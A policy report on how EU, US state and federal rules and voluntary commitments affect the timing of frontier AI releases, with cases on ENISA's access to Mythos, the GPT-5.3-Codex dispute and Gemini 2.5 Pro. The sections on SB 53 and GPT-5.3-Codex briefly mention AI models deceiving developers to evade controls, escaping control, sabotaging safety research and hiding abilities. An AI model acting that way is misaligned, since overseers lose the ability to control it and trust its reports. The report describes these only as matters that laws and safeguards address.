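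Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue, for ignoring a request. A company might accept such a fine to launch a very valuable model early, but it would still risk losing the European market through a recall.

A recall is unlikely to be immediate. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes a recital that also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product-surveillance regulation. These rights normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

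It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a model that is not yet available in Europe. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which suggests that the power begins at launch. But Articles 52 and 55 plainly cover some work done before launch. Courts have had little chance to settle the point because the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

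Once a developer has released a model to selected European customers, it has probably placed the model on the market, and the Commission could ask it not to give anyone else access. The Commission could therefore use its recall power to hold back a general release, even though it could not have stopped the first customers from getting access.

### Which duties can hold back a launch

| Duty | Trigger words | Type | Can it delay a launch by itself? |
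|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission (Article 52) | "within two weeks" | Document duty | No |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | "upon request" | Document duty | No |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | "make publicly available" | Document duty | Only if the summary is unfinished |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Article 55) | "assess and mitigate" | Implied release gate | Yes, but the Act sets no length |
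| Framework (Code) | "no later than two weeks before" | Document duty with a waiting period | Yes, mainly for newcomers |
| Decision that risks are acceptable (Code) | "will only proceed" | Release gate controlled by the developer | Yes |
| Outside evaluation (Code) | "in addition to internal" evaluations | Part of the developer's gate | Yes, if it finishes last |
| Model Report (Code) | "by the time they place" | Document duty | Rarely, given the late-filing option |
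| Incident report (Code) | "not later than" | Document duty | No |
| Information request (Article 91) | "set a period" | Document duty | No |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | "may request access" | Possible step towards recall | No |
| Restriction or recall (Article 93) | "restrict", "withdraw or recall" | Recall power | Probably not before a first release |

The AI Act, which is binding, mostly requires documentation and gives regulators the power to recall a model. The detailed conditions for releasing a model are in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The European rules most likely to delay a release therefore apply in full only to companies that agreed to them, so it is too simple to call Europe's rules mandatory and America's voluntary.

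A law's wording can show whether a developer had to wait, but not how long companies actually wait. A company would be wrong to blame a late European launch on the time needed for approval under the AI Act, because no such approval exists. Its lawyers may still add weeks because nobody is sure what counts as "state-of-the-art" testing, or it may launch before finishing its assessment and hope that the Commission doesn't notice.

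The Code creates a record that could help separate outside pressure from a developer's own choices. The Framework must describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and the Model Report must state whether their input informed the decision on that model. Signatories send both documents to the AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may never see the parts about outside influence.

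A confidential Model Report that only the AI Office reads can improve supervision, but it gives buyers no new evidence about the model, so any effect on them is limited.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

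A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. Articles 53 and 55 require it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It doesn't have to follow the Code's two-week wait or use outside evaluators if it can show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, but it may be less certain about what the Commission will accept. Neither article makes the Commission's assessment a condition of launch.

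Signing the Code doesn't remove that uncertainty entirely. Samwald and colleagues describe the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance, and its opening text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the detail in the safety chapter, since the Act does not mention a 20-day evaluation or a two-week wait. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", but thought this would improve safety if enough companies adopted the Code. The provision for alternative means partly addresses the complaint of overreach, because Meta can use another method if it can defend it to the Commission.

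Google signed the code of practice but warned that the rules could slow the release of AI in Europe. Its concerns included slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The concern about approvals hardly applies to the safety chapter, under which developers approve their own models. The Act partly addresses the concern about trade secrets by requiring officials to keep the information they receive confidential. This protects a company from its competitors, but the company still has to trust the Commission with the information.

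More than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act that summer, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled it out. The EU later postponed some duties through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no changes to Articles 52, 53 or 91 to 93, so the lobbying did not remove the main rules for frontier models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

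Developers had duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice, states that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's preferred tool, with formal powers available when talks are not enough.

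The Commission's informal talks with developers make its influence hard to measure. A developer may add a test or narrow a release after a private conversation, with no formal decision to record why. The Commission has reason to prefer talks because it depends on developers to explain how their models work, and developers have reason to cooperate because an informal agreement avoids a public finding against them.

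Two days before its powers took effect, the European Commission published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Firms that build products on a model can use the channel to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A customer that can't get adequate documentation from a developer can now complain to the regulator as well as enforce its contract.

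The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. A request can lead to an evaluation or a fine, but it does not itself suspend a model's release.

#### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented dispute of the period was over access to Anthropic's Mythos model for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic had previewed Mythos in April 2026 to vetted organisations only. After EU lobbying, the company offered ENISA access in late May, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then negotiated for months over what ENISA would get, and US limits on foreign access complicated the talks.

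The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The wait was about 15 weeks from Anthropic's offer and five months from the April preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) instead measures the wait from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

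The evidence points to a voluntary agreement rather than an order under the AI Act. Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect. A formal request under Article 92 must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline for giving access and the possible fines. The Commission's spokesman mentioned none of these and instead credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Article 92 also provides for access by the Commission and experts it appoints, but does not name ENISA.

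Legal pressure may still have helped. ENISA received the model less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access and impose fines, and Anthropic would have known throughout the negotiations when that power would take effect. The easing of the American limits may also explain the timing, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. The AI Act applied to both companies, so it does not easily explain why one took a week and the other 15 weeks. Willingness to share, security concerns and American restrictions are more likely explanations. In both cases ENISA got the model after other organisations were already using it, so its testing could not have delayed the first release.

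## What US state laws require when a model is deployed

California requires AI developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, but no official has to approve the report. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York has adopted most of the same text in a law that takes effect a year later.

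In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts for a new approach. SB 53 builds on the group's report. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

### Which models and releases SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can exceed California's threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

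The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with billions in investment but little revenue is exempt from these duties, however capable its model is.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model is excluded, so outsiders can test it for weeks before any report is due. A restricted release to selected customers counts as deployment, so the report is due when the first customers get the model, which may be months before the public does.

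### How a company's own policy becomes binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

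The framework required by SB 53 must cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its review of all this before deployment. The law lets the company decide the content of each, including which capabilities are too dangerous and how long testing should last.

Once a company has published its framework, SB 53 requires the company to follow it. If the company promises in the framework to have a particular safeguard in place before deploying any model above a certain threshold, it may not legally deploy such a model without it, even though the law does not specify that safeguard.

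A company can still change the conditions its framework sets for release, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. Read literally, this allows a developer to drop a safeguard, launch a model the following week and publish the change afterwards. The launch report would still have to describe what the company did under its framework, and a misleading account would be a separate violation. Making these commitments legally enforceable may also lead companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to breach.

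### The report due at launch

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

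This deadline can affect a launch date even though nobody approves the report. Suppose a model is ready on day 21 but its system card won't be finished until day 31. The developer can wait ten days, publish a shorter report on day 21, or launch without one and risk a penalty. The shorter report is often the easiest choice, because SB 53 requires only summaries. But a large developer can't honestly summarise the results of tests it hasn't finished, so it must first complete any test that its framework requires before deployment. California also has no equivalent of the EU's extension for late Model Reports. The deadline most affects companies that would otherwise publish their system cards after launch, and has no effect on those that already have the card ready.

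### Incidents, penalties and whistleblowers

Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but the list also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

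Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller developer that skips its basic report. The act gives no official the power to block or recall a model.

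Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework, so SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework required.

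The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said they were needed only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had made this statement to clarify it.

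On OpenAI's reading, the question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company said substitute tests and its experts' judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, showed that the model did not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the framework unambiguous.

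OpenAI's admission of ambiguity gives it a plausible answer to a charge of misleading the public, because SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. On that charge, a court would have to decide what the framework's wording required, and OpenAI chose that wording and could have amended it before launch. But judges may hesitate to penalise a company for breaching an unclear rule.

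The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode offers no evidence that SB 53 changed the timing of a launch. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) on launch day, so it met the deadline for the document, and the complaint came after customers had the model. If Midas was right, OpenAI would have had to build more safeguards before the release, which might have delayed it, or change its framework to comply. Developers keep their release schedules secret, so the public might never learn of a delay that SB 53 did cause.

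### New York drops its ban on unreasonable risk

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was stricter. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The National Law Review explains that critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have applied this test themselves and could have been sued if they judged wrongly. The prohibition had no time limit, so it could have kept a dangerous model from being deployed indefinitely.

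Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law removed the ban, along with the duty to commission an annual independent audit. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead adopts California's framework and launch report requirements almost word for word, effective 1 January 2027.

New York is stricter in some details. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider adding reporting requirements.

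A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nobody assesses the model. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change, so an established developer should have one on file long before a launch.

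### Audits that follow the calendar

New York dropped its audit provision, but Illinois lawmakers kept one in SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The bill had passed by early June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

An annual audit isn't tied to any particular launch. A model released the day after one audit could be in use for nearly a year before the next, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. The audit can still influence later releases. If auditors find that a company skipped a promised test, the company has a strong reason to run that test next time.

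Two California bills from 2025 concerned the people who audit or certify AI models. As introduced, SB 813 proposed letting private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify models, and giving developers of certified models some protection against injury claims. Certification was voluntary, but a developer that wanted protection from the first day of sales would have needed it before launch. The bill could therefore have affected release dates more than a compulsory yearly audit. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct, but it set no audit date for developers.

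The table compares the duties in California and New York with the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

| Duty | Trigger | Due date relative to release | Approval needed? | Who reads it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (both states) | Being a large frontier developer | No link; changes published within 30 days | No | Public | $1m per violation; up to $3m for repeats in New York |
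| Launch report (both states) | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | No | Public | Same, for large developers |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Developing, deploying or operating a model | Before any of these | No, but filing and payment are | State office, which publishes a list of filers | $1,000 a day, with other penalties possible |
| Internal-use risk summary (both states) | Internal use of frontier models | No link; usually every three months | No | State office | Same as framework |
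| Incident report (both states) | Critical safety incident | No link; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No | State office | Same as framework, for large developers |
| Audit (FRONTIER Act, proposed) | Being a large frontier developer | No link; once a year | No | Public and officials, with redactions | $1m per violation per day |

### Whether federal law should override the states

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also asked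 Congress for a national standard, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

Federal officials can influence state law without overriding it. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a frontier AI bill, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

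In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined national rules with limits on state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states in charge of activities at or after deployment. SB 53 is hard to classify under this division because its report is due at deployment, but much of the testing the report describes takes place during development.

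The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the section was aimed at, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were exempt.

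The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal replacement for the state laws, would also require a report before or at deployment, but would count each day of delay as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million, compared with a $1 million limit for a single violation in California. A developer releasing a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publishing the report if it sent it to the Commerce Department by the time of that release. The Act would classify companies as large if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, which would include some companies that California's revenue test misses.

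The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no state law discussed here contains. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Because the power covers work before launch, it could stop a first release, which the EU's Article 93 probably cannot. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess their safeguards continually. The organisation would have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but developers would not need its approval to launch.

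One argument for a single federal rule is that developers usually release a model across the whole country, so the strictest large state can in practice set the conditions for everyone. New York's original ban could have had this effect. Another argument is that a federal agency can draw on intelligence about threats that a state office is unlikely to have.

Supporters of federal pre-emption also cite the cost of complying with many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. It estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as firms adopt AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and the count covers AI bills of every kind. Launching a frontier model currently involves little duplicate work,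 because one system card can meet both California's and New York's requirements. Both states may also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, though developers would still have to send New York a copy.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace state protections with weaker federal ones and seldom update them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter that month, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the freeze to get courts to strike down state measures. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its pre-emption clause.

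On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that moved towards the opponents' position. It proposed a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The federal bill's 72-hour limit for incident reports would probably replace California's 15-day limit, while a state could still bring back a ban like New York's. It is not always obvious which law is more protective, for example when one requires more frequent audits and the other gives auditors better access.

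Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control the House, and their incoming caucus chair, Ted Lieu, has said he would reject a federal ceiling (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

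## Voluntary promises and how far they were kept

Before any state required a launch report, the largest developers had promised governments that they would test new models and publish the results. Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises, so the record since 2023 gives some idea of how developers behave when only their reputation and their relations with officials are at stake. The record is hard to interpret because the promises seldom include dates and are sometimes unclear about which models they cover.

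### What developers promised about releases

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, two of which directly concern releases (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, for major public releases. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial tests.

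The text sets no deadline for the report, so a company can publish it weeks after launch and still claim to have kept its word. It also doesn't specify which version of a model outsiders will test. GovAI, a research centre, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that outside experts might see only an early version that later changes in training. GovAI also found it unclear whether senior managers had to hear the red-teaming results before deciding to launch.

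The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves with every launch, a company that releases a model slightly weaker than a rival's best does not have to publish a report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed the wording when eight more companies joined in September 2023. The new version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

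On 21 May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below those thresholds. This promise could in principle postpone a launch indefinitely, but each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies may also revise their approach as the science changes, provided they explain the revision publicly.

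The Seoul signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments. They also promised to consider outside test results "as appropriate", including results from their home governments, which the text defines as those of the countries where they are headquartered. An American developer that turns away British testers is therefore not clearly breaking the Seoul commitments.

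Testing agreements with the US government followed in August 2024. NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that OpenAI and Anthropic would give its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

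Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with few or no safeguards so testers can measure what the underlying model can do. Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing period or a power to hold back a launch. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on each developer's consent.

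The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control. Each company agrees to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking into other systems
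- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no regulatory requirement, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers requires an audit before release. A company could therefore release a model one month, have an auditor examine its controls the next, and still comply with the accord. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

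| Promise | Work before release | Part played by outsiders | What the company publishes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Red-teaming of major releases | Some of the red-teaming | Report on each significant release | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk assessment; no release above the company's thresholds | Results considered "as appropriate" | Safety framework; explanation of outsiders' role | Framework by the next summit; none for individual models |
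| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Access for government testers | Testing and feedback | Nothing specified in the announcements | None announced |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Monitoring during training | Assessment of controls | Nothing in the four layers | None |

The 2023 commitments asked companies to publish a document for each release. The 2026 accord covers how a company runs its controls year-round and does not ask for any document that customers or the public could read.

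### How companies scored

Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and scored 16 companies using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

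The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, took the top six places. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US institute. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do.

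Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above two thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be the right one, because even if the other five companies had all scored two thirds, the average for all 16 would be only 20.8%.

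The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a wider measure, with 100 indicators that range from training data to a model's effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

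The fall from 58 to 41 has several causes. The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI and DeepSeek. New entrants don't explain the whole fall, because six returning companies also lost points, ranging from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral, with Meta losing 29. Part of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used for training in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

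The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which an independent panel of experts judged nine companies in six domains. The institute is an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the top scores as 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it worked with a varied set of outside testers.

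The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This finding bears more closely on release dates than the grades do, because a promise to stop at a certain level of risk is the kind most likely to delay a model. The companies weakened or dropped these promises while their models were getting more capable.

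Signing a government's document was a poor predictor of a company's score in the index. Mistral signed all of the EU's Code of Practice and came last, while Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth to fourth. Wan and colleagues found that the Code's signatories scored slightly higher on transparency, but most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, which have little to do with when or how a company releases a model.

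### Why scores for published documents can mislead

In the study of the White House commitments, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. The companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. Publishing every detail of how they protect model weights could also help thieves, so a low score on security may reflect either poor protection or sensible secrecy.

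High scores can be just as misleading. The commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models of that kind and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct might undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

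Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit transparency reports, and those that submitted one and corresponded with the researchers scored considerably higher. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. A company with a large policy staff can therefore score higher than one with the same practices but no staff to prepare a report.

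The main weakness for judging release timing is that a document counts the same whether a company publishes it on launch day or three months later. Google's 77% reflected evidence up to the end of 2024. Less than three months after that, Google released its most capable model without a safety report.

The scores don't measure what companies would have done without the promises. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies have good commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state what they changed after making a commitment, which would be better evidence than another count of documents.

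### When system cards appeared

The gap between a launch and its system card is easier to measure than overall compliance. It also shows whether the card could have delayed the launch, since a card that appears three weeks after launch did not hold it back.

| Model | Developer | Launch | First system card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
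| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | About six weeks |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Promised for launch day | None, if OpenAI kept its promise |

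The Grok 4 entry is uncertain because TIME reported at the end of August 2025, nine days after the date on xAI's card, that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either the magazine missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. A saved copy of the web page would be stronger evidence of when xAI posted the card than the date printed on it.

OpenAI declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The company's o3 and o4-mini models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's explanation fits the White House commitments, which covered only models beyond the frontier. The commitments therefore left out models slightly weaker than the best, even though such models can still reach a very large number of users.

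The late and missing cards in this small sample are all from the first seven months of 2025, and the later cards came out on launch day or were due then. OpenAI went from a 22-day gap between launch and card in February 2025 to a same-day card for GPT-5 in August, five months before California's launch-report law took effect. The EU's first duties for general-purpose models began five days before GPT-5's launch, but they did not require a public system card. Public criticism that spring or better planning at OpenAI could explain the change as well as the new laws could.

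### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", available on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival models on industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it offered the model to all users of its free service without publishing anything about safety tests.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental, and that it would publish one when it launched the production version. Doshi added that the company had already run its safety tests. A week later Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had examined the model, but Google's statement did not answer.

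Google published a short card on 16 April, the day it relabelled the model a "preview". PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the group that campaigned on the issue, describes the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental one. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The new pages mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

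In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the exact dates.

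Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that its models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British institute, and that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then disclosed that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

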